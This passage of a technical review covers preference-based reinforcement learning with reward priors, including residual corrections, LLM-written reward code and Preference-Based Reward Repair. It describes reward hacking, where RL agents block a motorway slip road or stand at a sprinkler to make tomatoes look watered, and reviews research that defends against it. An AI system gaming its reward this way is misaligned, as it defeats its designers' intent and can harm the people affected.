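These results are better evidence than those above for combining a prior with preferences. Agents trained on either hand-written prior alone almost never succeeded. On Sweep-into, PEBBLE almost never succeeded either, but the combination worked. The distance prior becomes misleading as soon as the object moves, because it still rewards the gripper for being near where the object was, so the residual has to learn to override it.

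Agents using the imitation prior had an additional advantage because they also started with the network trained to interpret images during imitation. When Cao and colleagues started every method with this network, agents using either hand-written prior improved and surpassed those using the imitation prior, which still learned quickly. PEBBLE still did badly on Sweep-into.

### Experiments with fewer labels

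Other experiments used fewer labels, either by asking fewer questions each time or by asking less often. The table shows final success rates, again with a scripted teacher.

| Task and labels | PEBBLE | Moving prior | Reaching prior | Full prior | Imitation prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep-into, 5,000 | 38% | 63% | 94% | 96% | 79% |
| Button-press, 5,000 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| Button-press, 2,000 | 85% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 76% |
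| Button-press, 1,000 | 59% | 84% | 96% | 97% | 46% |
| Button-press, 50 every 10,000 steps | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Button-press, 50 every 20,000 steps | 55% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 83% |

On Button-press, 1,000 labels with the reaching prior gave a slightly better result than 5,000 labels without a prior. The 4,000 labels saved would take a person three to six hours. But the result with the full prior barely changes between 5,000 and 1,000 labels, which suggests that the labels contributed little and that an agent might have done about as well without any.

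With the moving prior, the agent's success rate falls as the number of labels is reduced, so the agent did depend on them. It did about as well with 2,000 labels as PEBBLE did with 5,000, which gives a more cautious estimate of roughly 60% fewer labels.

The imitation prior did not save labels here. It did worse than PEBBLE with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 labels. Cao and colleagues suggest that the imitation reward was not enough to guide the agent by itself, so success depended more on a residual that had few labels to learn from.

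The timing of the questions mattered as well as their number. PEBBLE succeeded 55% of the time when it asked 50 questions every 20,000 steps (2,500 labels over a million steps), compared with 85% when it received 2,000 labels in small batches every 5,000 steps. Long gaps between questions leave the agent training on an outdated reward, and a prior seems to make this less harmful.

### Wrong answers

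Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of unreliable teacher on Button-press. A stochastic teacher chose between segments with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, so it made mistakes mainly when the two segments were almost equally good. A mistaken teacher gave the wrong answer to 10% of queries, no matter how obvious the right one was. The table shows success rates averaged over training.

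| Method | Error-free | Stochastic | 10% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 71% | 75% | 18% |
| Moving prior | 76% | 75% | 17% |
| Reaching prior | 87% | 86% | 34% |
| Full prior | 88% | 86% | 33% |
| Imitation prior | 74% | 69% | 35% |

The stochastic teacher had almost no effect on the results. The true reward can reach 10 per step, so the totals of two 50-step segments often differ by much more than 10. Even at a difference of 10, the teacher's chance of answering wrongly is below 0.01%. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well the method works with real people, who also make mistakes when the difference is large.

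The mistaken teacher caused a collapse with every prior. With the full prior, the labels probably did more harm than good, since that prior alone already contained most of what the agent needed. The missing penalty may be part of the reason. In the Gaussian derivation, the penalty pulls the residual towards zero unless the answers consistently support a correction, but with the tanh function, even a few wrong answers can push the residual to its limit. The paper does not compare the two versions. The Atari contractors made errors at up to the mistaken teacher's rate, so this weakness is likely to matter in practice.

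### Priors that are wrong or empty

To test the effect of a bad prior, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the full prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the object and the object for staying away from its target. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful on Door-unlock. An agent trained with a learned residual as well eventually succeeded 100% of the time, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE did without any prior.

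During the first 30,000 steps, the reversed prior made up most of the total reward. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 labels, the total reward agreed with nearly all the true preferences. A reversed prior is relatively easy to correct because it contains the same information as the right one. The residual takes the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that people prefer segments where that value is low. This result shows that the method can recover from one large error. An error that affects only certain situations may be harder to find, because people can correct it only if those situations appear in the queries.

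With a prior reward of zero everywhere, the method did slightly worse than PEBBLE. This prior adds no information, so the method amounts to PEBBLE without the exploration phase. It probably did worse because its first queries showed poorer behaviour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that the method did worse on tasks designed to provoke reward hacking because the prior alone guided exploration poorly.

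### Reward code from a language model

An engineer can also ask a language model to write the prior. *CoRe: Combined Rewards with Vision-Language Model Feedback* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) shows how good such code is on its own and how much a learned correction adds. GPT-4.1 mini wrote reward functions from a task description and definitions of the state variables, producing four candidates in each of five rounds. After each round, the program kept the candidate that agreed with the most preference labels, and the language model based the next round's candidates on it.

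Selecting a prior this way takes little compute, because checking code against stored labels does not require training an agent for each candidate. It can also avoid some reward hacking. On a hammering task, choosing the code whose robot drove the nail in furthest could favour one that struck it with the handle, whereas people comparing behaviours could rate that one lower.

The program adds the code's reward to a residual that a neural network learns from images, limiting each to between −0.5 and 0.5. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied all the preference labels, so no people took part. The table shows success rates with each part alone and with both together, averaged over three runs.

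| Task | First code | Code after four revisions | Learned reward | Code and learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep into a hole | 36% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Press a button | 17% | 59% | 9% | 100% |
| Turn a dial | 35% | 89% | 36% | 98% |
| Hammer a nail | 34% | 54% | 49% | 98% |
| Insert a peg | 50% | 88% | 36% | 100% |

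The first version of the reward code was sufficient for two tasks and poor on most of the others. Using preference labels to select revisions helped a great deal, but for pressing a button and hammering, neither the code nor the learned reward worked well alone. With both, the agent succeeded nearly every time. The code gives the agent enough direction to produce informative segments, and the learned reward adds what the code leaves out.

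Ni, Lu and Cai used 500 labels per robot-arm task. When they checked the labelling model against task completion, 23% of its definite answers were wrong. It is unclear why their method worked despite these errors when a 10% error rate was enough to ruin the results in experiments by Cao and colleagues. The model could leave a pair unlabelled, and it did so for a third of them, which may have removed many of the most harmful labels. A full run cost $0.37 in model fees and took a little over two hours.

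The revised code did worse than the learned reward alone on folding cloth. The shape of a piece of cloth is much harder to capture in a short formula than the position of a rigid object, which takes only a few numbers to describe.

### Human answers and a real robot

Cao and colleagues used human labels in one small experiment on Window-open. People answered 20 queries every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. The agent with the moving prior learned faster than PEBBLE. Both received the same number of labels, so this experiment also measures learning speed, not how much human effort the prior saves.

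The labels were not fully independent of the benchmark, because the interface showed each segment's total reward above the animation, and Cao and colleagues advised participants to refer to it when they could not decide. They report that participants did not simply follow the totals, and give examples in which most preferred the segment with the lower total. Still, someone teaching a robot a new task would have no such total to consult.

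The robot experiments used a Franka arm and policies trained in simulation on scripted labels. In Reach, the gripper had to move to a cube, and the prior measured the gripper's distance from the target along only one axis. In Push and Pick-and-Reach, the arm had to move the cube to a goal, and the agents had the reaching prior. The table shows success on the real arm over 20 attempts with each of three trained policies.

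| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | With a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33% | 45% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

On Reach and Push, the prior led to earlier success, but PEBBLE nearly caught up. The prior made the difference between success and failure only on Pick-and-Reach. The true reward for that task may partly explain this, because its term for approaching the cube is almost flat at a distance and has fallen to half a percent of its maximum at 30 centimetres. The reaching prior keeps changing with distance however far the arm is from the cube, so it can guide the arm there.

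### The effort that goes into a prior

None of these comparisons includes the time spent on the prior. A distance formula takes minutes to write, much less than the hours needed for thousands of labels. But the formula works only if the robot can measure the distance. The real arm used two cameras and printed markers to track the cube, and an engineer would have to set up something similar for each new object. The imitation prior requires 50 or 100 demonstrations and a round of training.

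More complicated tasks need more complicated priors. The designer usually writes a reward, trains an agent, looks for unwanted behaviour and edits the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this process as slow and dependent on reinforcement learning expertise that many specialists in other fields lack. If a prior has already gone through several such rounds, that work counts against the labels it saves.

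Choosing between priors also takes effort. Cao and colleagues could see which prior worked best because the benchmark measured success. With 1,000 labels on Button-press, final success ranged from 46% to 97% depending on the prior. Someone with a new task has no such measure and may be unable to do a full training run for each candidate. A quicker test, based on the selection step used by Ni, Lu and Cai, is to collect a small batch of labels and count how many each prior predicts correctly. A prior that gets nearly all of them wrong would also be useful, since reversing its sign would make it right about the same pairs.

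## Repairing a reward that leads the agent astray: Preference-Based Reward Repair

The hand-written priors that Cao and colleagues gave their robot arms were incomplete, but most of them guided the arm in a useful direction. Other prior rewards can look sensible but produce terrible behaviour when an agent maximises them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used a traffic simulation in which an agent controls some of the cars on a motorway and simulated human drivers control the rest. The goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. The most capable agents stopped their own cars on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down for anyone merging. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped cars stuck on the slip road.

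*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preference labels to repair rewards like this one. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction and adds it to the prior reward, as the residual method does. The two methods differ in which behaviours people compare and in how the program fits the correction.

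### Rewards that fail when agents get better

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks. Some gave the wrong weight to one of several goals. Others measured the wrong thing, such as speed instead of journey time, or measured the right thing in only part of the area that mattered. Five of the nine led to worse results on the true reward, and in four of these the results dropped suddenly as the agent's neural network got bigger. In the motorway task, smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop. An engineer who tests a reward on a weak agent may therefore miss its flaws.

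Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why such rewards look sensible to the people who write them. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, because they hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely. The correlation breaks down only when an agent reaches situations that ordinary driving never produces. Their remedy, which requires no labels, penalises the agent for reaching situations that a reference policy (an existing way of acting) rarely reaches. In their theory, the right strength for the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the prior reward and the true reward under the reference policy.

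The table shows true rewards from their experiments, with the best of the penalties they tried. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Prior reward alone | Prior reward with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
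| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 21% in the pandemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty, which nobody could do on a new task. Still, an engineer with a good reference policy may not need any preference labels.

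*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sorts defences against reward hacking into those that correct the reward, those that restrain the agent under a fixed reward and those that involve people. PBRR involves people in correcting the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed it for cases where the reference policy performs too poorly for restraint to work. A strong penalty for departing from that policy would hold the agent close to its poor behaviour, and a weak one would let the agent exploit the reward.

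### Train, compare, correct

With $r^0$ for the prior reward and $s'$ for the state that follows an action, the reward in round $t$ is

$$\hat r_t(s,a,s') = r^0(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g_t$ is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward and records $k$ trajectories from the agent and $k$ from the reference policy. People compare each agent trajectory with each reference trajectory, which takes $k^2$ queries. The program then fits a new correction to all the labels collected so far.

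The reference policy can be a set of rough rules, a previously used policy, or an imitation of a few demonstrations. It only has to provide a contrast. If the current reward overrates some behaviour, the agent will show it, and people will see it next to something different.

### The three-part loss

The program divides the labelled pairs into those that the prior reward ranks in the same order as the person, $\mathcal{D}^+$, and the rest, $\mathcal{D}^-$. It then minimises

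$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r^0+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2,$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages any correction to pairs that the prior reward already ranks correctly. The $\lambda_2$ term applies to pairs it ranks wrongly, and discourages corrections only to the trajectory that the person preferred.

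Suppose the prior reward gives the agent's trajectory a total of 5 and a reference trajectory a total of 3, but the person prefers the reference trajectory. The table compares several corrections, with $\lambda_2 = 1$.

| Correction | Agent's trajectory | Reference trajectory | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Lower the agent's by 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
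| Raise the reference's by 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.31 | 9 | 9.31 |
| Change both by 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 2.56 |

The three corrections fit the person's answer equally well, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the totals. Lowering the agent's total incurs by far the smallest penalty. In practice, the reference trajectory's total may still change slightly. Once the agent's total has fallen by 3, the loss is lowest when the reference trajectory's total rises by 0.12.

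This choice affects what the next agent tries. For example, another trajectory that nobody has compared yet might have a prior total of 4. If the program has lowered the total for the agent's trajectory to 2, this other trajectory has the highest reward, so the next agent will try it. If the program had raised the total for the reference trajectory to 6 instead, the next agent would imitate the reference policy.

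If the untried trajectory is also the one the person wants most, a single label is enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of options. In their example, an agent picks one of $n$ actions, and PBRR finds the best one after one query, whereas comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ queries on average. They built the example to suit the method, and they give another in which it fails. Suppose the trajectory the person wants most has a prior total of only 2.5. The next agent still tries the trajectory worth 4, and the person prefers it to the reference trajectory. The prior reward already ranks the two that way, so the loss discourages further changes, and no agent ever tries the best behaviour.

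PBRR therefore depends on an assumption about how people's rewards go wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect hand-written rewards to be optimistic, meaning that they never give a transition less than its true reward, and argue that most known examples of reward hacking fit this. But in episodes of fixed length, adding a large enough constant to every reward would make any prior optimistic by this definition without changing what PBRR does. How the prior ranks behaviours matters more, and PBRR works best if the prior ranks the best behaviour above any mediocre behaviour that would still beat the reference policy.

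The penalties also weaken over time, so labels can eventually outweigh this assumption. In the experiments, both $\lambda$ values are 10 divided by the number of pairs the prior reward ranks correctly.

### The four tasks

Three of the tasks come from Pan and colleagues, and the tomato grid comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small test environments.

| Task | Effect of maximising the prior reward | Reference policy | Labels per round |
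|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic rules | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low, because the reward omits their political cost | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Dose insulin | Low spending at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Control cars in traffic | Cars block the slip road | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
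| Water tomatoes on a grid | The agent stands at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Trained on a layout with only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

In the insulin task, what counts as hacking depends on which reward the benchmark's designer treats as the true one. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the flawed one, and found that larger networks reduced the risk but spent more. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the swapped version. An agent that spends freely to keep the patient healthy is therefore hacking its reward in Pan and colleagues' version but succeeding in the swapped one.

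A scripted teacher supplied all the labels, choosing between trajectories with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true reward. It compared whole trajectories, except in the insulin task, where the program cut each one into three. Earlier research had found that people judge short segments by how much worse the actions are than the best possible ones, rather than by total reward. Calculating that difference required too much computation here, and the researchers argue that reward totals over whole trajectories are a more faithful substitute than totals over short clips. But each label then gives less information about which moments mattered.

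It also makes human time harder to estimate. At the three to five seconds per answer measured in 2017, the 6,241 labels in one round of the pandemic task would take five to nine hours. But a person could hardly compare two six-month lockdown policies, or two records of nearly a week of insulin doses, that quickly. On the other hand, the labels cover only 158 trajectories. Fewer than 1,000 well-chosen, error-free comparisons would rank them all, so a real project could probably ask far fewer questions per round.

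### Results against the baselines

Most of the baselines leave out or replace one part of PBRR.

| Method | Uses the prior reward | What the teacher compares | Penalty for leaving the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Yes | Agent with reference policy | No |
| Residual model | Yes | Agent with itself | No |
| Residual model with penalty | Yes | Agent with reference policy | Yes |
| From scratch | No | The pairs it is most uncertain about | No |
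| From scratch with penalty | No | Agent with reference policy | Yes |
| Penalty alone | Yes | Nothing | Yes |

The methods with a penalty had an advantage because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and strength. They ran every method three times.

After two rounds of labels, PBRR clearly outperformed every baseline on all the tasks except traffic control, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks and outperformed its reference policy on each. Some baselines eventually caught up, but their performance fluctuated between rounds. This is a serious problem in practice because an engineer without access to the true reward wouldn't know which round had produced a good agent.

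Three runs are few for such unstable methods, so the researchers later added six more, mostly with fewer rounds. On every task except traffic control, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round. After the first labels came in, no baseline was significantly better than PBRR on any task.

The tomato grid shows how the prior reward helps. After 1,800 labels, the reward learned from scratch favored being next to a tomato, because the better trajectory in many labeled pairs had visited more tomatoes. The agent trained on it therefore stayed beside one. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The prior reward already contains this rule, so PBRR needs to correct only the reward for the sprinkler.

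Adding techniques from other methods to learning from scratch did not close its gap with PBRR. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried PEBBLE's exploration phase, with and without a bonus for visiting states whose reward was uncertain. PBRR still had better early results on every task except traffic control, where the version with the bonus matched it after one round. They suspect that broad exploration provides little useful information when most of an agent's options are bad, as with insulin doses. On the tomato grid, they also added REED's prediction of what follows from each action, which made the results worse.

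### Why the residual model falls short here

The residual model did well on robot arms but poorly on these tasks, even though it starts from the same prior reward as PBRR. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced the cause on the tomato grid. The first agent goes straight to the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. Its trajectories differ in how many of these it waters, so the labels raise the reward for that part of the grid. The next agent goes there again, and the tomatoes in the other half never appear in a query. More labels only refine the reward in a region where the agent already spends too much time.

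They suggest that on the robot arms, the agent made real progress towards the goal by maximising the prior reward, so its own behaviour contained useful comparisons. This fits the results of Cao and colleagues, whose agents often learned quickly from the prior alone. But their method also recovered from a prior with its sign reversed, so a misleading prior does not always make it fail. Recovery seems to depend on whether the agent's behaviour varies enough to expose the mistake.

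Other differences may have contributed. The baseline keeps the tanh limit, which caps the correction at 1 per step. In the insulin experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward averages about −8 per step for a good agent and −104 for one that exploits the prior reward. If the prior reward needs corrections of that size, the baseline can't make them. The comparison also uses PPO for every method, whereas Cao and colleagues mainly used soft actor-critic. Finally, the correction is written as a function of the transition alone, while theirs also receives the prior reward's value.

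The paper is also unclear about which trajectories the baseline's queries included. Its main text describes queries about the agent's own behaviour. But an appendix describes the baseline as identical to learning from scratch except for the correction, and queries in learning from scratch could also include trajectories from the reference policy.

### Which parts of PBRR matter

Comparing the agent with a reference policy is not enough by itself. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept those comparisons but used only the ordinary preference loss, the results were worse and less stable on all four tasks. On the tomato grid, the reference policy waters three tomatoes and is preferred in nearly all early labels. The ordinary loss raises the reward for those three, so the next agent goes to them and ignores the rest.

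The loss is not enough by itself either. Adding it to the two residual baselines let them match PBRR only in traffic control. The other three tasks also required the comparisons with the reference policy.

The separate penalties mattered less consistently. Dropping one of them made no difference in traffic control or on the tomato grid. The penalty that protects correctly ranked pairs mattered more in the pandemic task, while the one that protects preferred trajectories mattered more in insulin dosing.

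The researchers also tried using half of each round's labels to compare the agent's trajectories with one another. This slowed early learning on the tomato grid and in the pandemic task, and performance in insulin dosing fell in later rounds. But the mixture eventually did better than standard PBRR in the pandemic task. Once an agent is far better than the reference policy, comparing the two probably reveals little about how to improve further.

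### How wrong the prior reward can be

The insulin dosing task violates the optimism assumption because its prior reward penalises good treatment for its cost, but PBRR still did best on it. In a further test on the tomato grid, the prior reward penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible result, but it needed more labels.

Two other tests are less informative. A traffic reward that left out the term for speed took only one round to repair. For the pandemic task, the researchers cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth and called the resulting prior pessimistic. But a smaller penalty raises the reward everywhere, so this prior is still optimistic by their own definition.

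When a randomly initialised neural network replaced the written reward, PBRR did not get close to the best result on the tomato grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch when the prior contains no information. The loss preserves the prior reward until labels contradict it, which is harmful if that reward is uninformative.

They tested noisier labels only on the tomato grid. Slightly more noise made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise parameter. With the doubled parameter, a pair that the teacher had labeled correctly 90% of the time would be labeled correctly 75% of the time.

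### What the theorems cover

The paper's main theorem concerns regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, for a version of PBRR with an additional check. The program tracks every policy that could still be the best given the labels so far, and finds the two whose difference is most uncertain. It compares the agent with the reference policy only if both could still be the best and the uncertainty about their difference is more than $1/C_1$ of the uncertainty for the most uncertain pair. Otherwise, it requests a preference label for the most uncertain pair.

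The theorem assumes that a trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Regret over $T$ rounds then grows at most in proportion to $C_1\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and task-dependent constants. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. An earlier algorithm that uses no prior reward has the same guarantee without the factor $C_1$. The theorem therefore shows that relying on the reference policy does limited harm, but it does not show that a prior reward saves labels.

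The theorem does not cover the tested version of PBRR. The proof requires $C_1$ to be at least 1, but the experiments set it to 0, which switches off the check, because finding every policy that could still be the best is not feasible with neural reward models. Putting 0 into the formula would give a regret of zero, which is clearly wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did run the version with the check in three random six-state environments. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. They had to set the program's confidence far higher than the theorem allows, because otherwise it would not have ruled out any policies. The test also used the ordinary preference loss, so it did not evaluate the three-part loss.

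The version without the check has a different guarantee. If the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof measures each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. An agent that is optimal for the repaired reward has no shortfall under that reward, so no reference trajectory can beat its trajectories. If the repaired reward agrees with every label, and every label is correct, then no reference trajectory can beat them under the true reward either.

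This argument depends on error-free labels based on the shortfall, comparisons that cover every trajectory either policy could produce, a repaired reward that fits all those comparisons, penalties that shrink to zero, and an agent that is exactly optimal for its reward. The experiments do not meet these conditions because they used noisy labels based on total reward and a limited sample of trajectories. The guarantee does not ensure that the policy will ever stop changing or be better than the reference policy.

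### How much comes from the reference policy

The default reference policies contain knowledge of their own, such as how people drive or how governments responded to a pandemic. To find out how much PBRR relies on this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced them with randomly initialised networks, and performance was largely unchanged. They conclude that the reference policy's coverage, meaning which situations it reaches that the agent does not, matters more than its good behaviour, and that a random policy should be sufficient for many tasks.

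On the tomato grid, the random policy only has to reveal the mistake in the prior reward. An agent that wanders at random waters only a few tomatoes, but that is still more than one that stands at the sprinkler. The labels therefore rank wandering higher, and the program lowers the reward for the sprinkler. The rest of the prior reward guides the next agent.

The original reference policies may still have helped in another way. In every task except the tomato grid, each new agent starts training from the reference policy's weights, and the paper does not make clear whether the test with random policies changed this. The starting point can matter a great deal. On the tomato grid, an agent that started from the reference policy never found the sprinkler exploit, and the researchers had to use random weights to produce the problem they wanted to study. The baselines had the same starting points,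 so this doesn't explain PBRR's lead over them.

A random reference policy also works only if the exploit is worse than random behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot damages a tenth of its parcels because its reward counts only speed. A person would still prefer it to a robot that moves at random and delivers nothing. The prior reward would rank every pair as the person did, so PBRR would leave the reward unchanged. The reference policy would have to deliver parcels slowly but intact to expose this fault.

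## Judgements of pretrained models as priors: ROVED and MaPPO

Reward repair starts with a reward that someone has written in terms of quantities the program can measure. A pretrained model can judge behaviour from much less, such as a photograph and the words "open the door". Its judgements are often wrong, so a learning method needs a way to select which ones to rely on. ROVED, a method for robots, uses such a model to label most pairs of segments and sends some of the doubtful pairs to a more reliable teacher. MaPPO, a method for language models, uses a pretrained reward model to set how strongly each preference label changes the policy.

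### From a sentence and an image to a label

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, built ROVED around a vision-language embedding model. This consists of two networks, one for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned pictures gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. With $l$ for the task description and $o_t$ for the image at step $t$, the score is the cosine similarity

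$$r_t = \frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o_t)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert},$$

where $F_L$ and $F_I$ are the text and image networks. ROVED adds up the scores of a segment's 50 images and labels the segment with the higher total as better. If one segment's images average 0.25 and the other's 0.24, the totals are 12.5 and 12, and the first segment wins. It would also win with averages of 0.2401 and 0.2400, because the label doesn't record the size of the lead.

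These labels each take less than a hundredth of a second to produce, but they are crude. When Ghosh and colleagues trained agents directly on the scores of two such models, LIV and DecisionNCE, the agents had no meaningful success.

### Which pairs go to the teacher

ROVED does not measure uncertainty by how close the two totals are. Instead, it checks whether the label agrees with the reward model that the agent is learning from. For a definite label $\tilde y$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction is

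$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde y \,\|\, P_\theta) = -\ln P_\theta(\tilde y),$$

where $P_\theta(\tilde y)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to that label. This is the same as the label's cross-entropy loss.

The filter comes from Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, who designed it for teachers that make random mistakes. Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds $\rho$. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. A wrong label therefore has a divergence of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, or roughly $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$. The program trusts labels whose divergence is below

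$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels trusted in the last update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $s_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is more lenient at first, when the agent's behaviour is changing quickly.

There is also an upper threshold, $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9. If a label's divergence exceeds it, the reward model gives that label a probability below 0.1%, and the program reverses the label without a query. Only pairs between the two thresholds can go to the teacher. With $\rho = 0.2$, $s_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the lower threshold is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 11%.

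| Probability the reward model gives the label | Divergence | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | keeps the label |
| 50% | 0.7 | keeps the label |
| 5% | 3.0 | may ask the teacher |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | reverses the label |

In this example, a pair on which the reward model is completely uncertain never reaches the teacher, because the filter selects pairs on which the two models disagree, not pairs on which either model is uncertain.

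The teacher first answers 250 queries. After that, the program draws 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and sends up to 32 uncertain ones to the teacher, until the budget runs out. The reward model trains on 30,000 labels in total, and the embedding model supplies the ones the teacher doesn't.

### Adapting the embedding model

The teacher's answers train the reward model and also improve the embedding model. Ghosh and colleagues leave the embedding model's two large networks unchanged, add a small two-layer network after each, and train these small networks on the teacher's answers with the usual preference loss. The small networks start with random weights, so the embedding model's scores probably mean little until the small networks have trained on the first 250 answers.

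A second loss needs no labels. From the adapted embeddings of two successive images, a small network has to predict the action that the robot took between them:

$$\big\lVert f\big(G_I(F_I(o_t)),\,G_I(F_I(o_{t+1}))\big) - a_t \big\rVert^2,$$

where $G_I$ is the added image network. The teacher's answers mostly concern the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, and this loss helps the embedding model cope with the better behaviour that comes later. Without it, success rates rose at first and then declined.

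### Where the 80% and 90% come from

The experiments covered eight of Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. The baselines were PEBBLE, its successors SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, and the two embedding models on their own. To set the budgets, Ghosh and colleagues ran PEBBLE with 1,000 to 30,000 labels and found the smallest number that gave more than 50% success on each task. They then compared ROVED with PEBBLE given a similar or somewhat larger budget, and with PEBBLE given a much larger one. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* lists the numbers for four tasks.

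| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE, smaller budget | PEBBLE, larger budget | Reduction from the larger | Reduction from the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 80% | 67% |
| Press a button | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 63% | 25% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 0% |

The reported savings compare ROVED with PEBBLE when PEBBLE had a larger query budget and the two performed about equally well. The 80% saving applies only to opening a drawer. The saving was two-thirds for sweeping an object into a hole and about half for most tasks.

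These percentages are rough because the budgets are so far apart. PEBBLE did worse than ROVED with the smaller budget and about as well with the larger one, so the number of labels it needs to match ROVED lies somewhere between the two. For closing a door, the reduction in labels could be anywhere from almost nothing to 50%. ROVED's advantage over SURF and Meta-Reward-Net is easier to interpret, because all three methods had the same number of teacher labels and ROVED did better on every task.

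The 90% reduction comes from reusing an embedding model. Ghosh and colleagues adapted the model while teaching an agent to open a door, then used it as the starting point for opening a drawer. With this reuse, ROVED matched PEBBLE on the drawer task using 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. Without it, ROVED needed 5,000, which is already an 80% reduction. The 2,500 also appears to leave out the labels used for the door task. ROVED saved only about half the labels on that task, so the combined saving across both tasks must be below 90%. In the other test of reuse, from closing a window to opening it, the reduction was at least 75%.

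### The teacher was almost certainly a program

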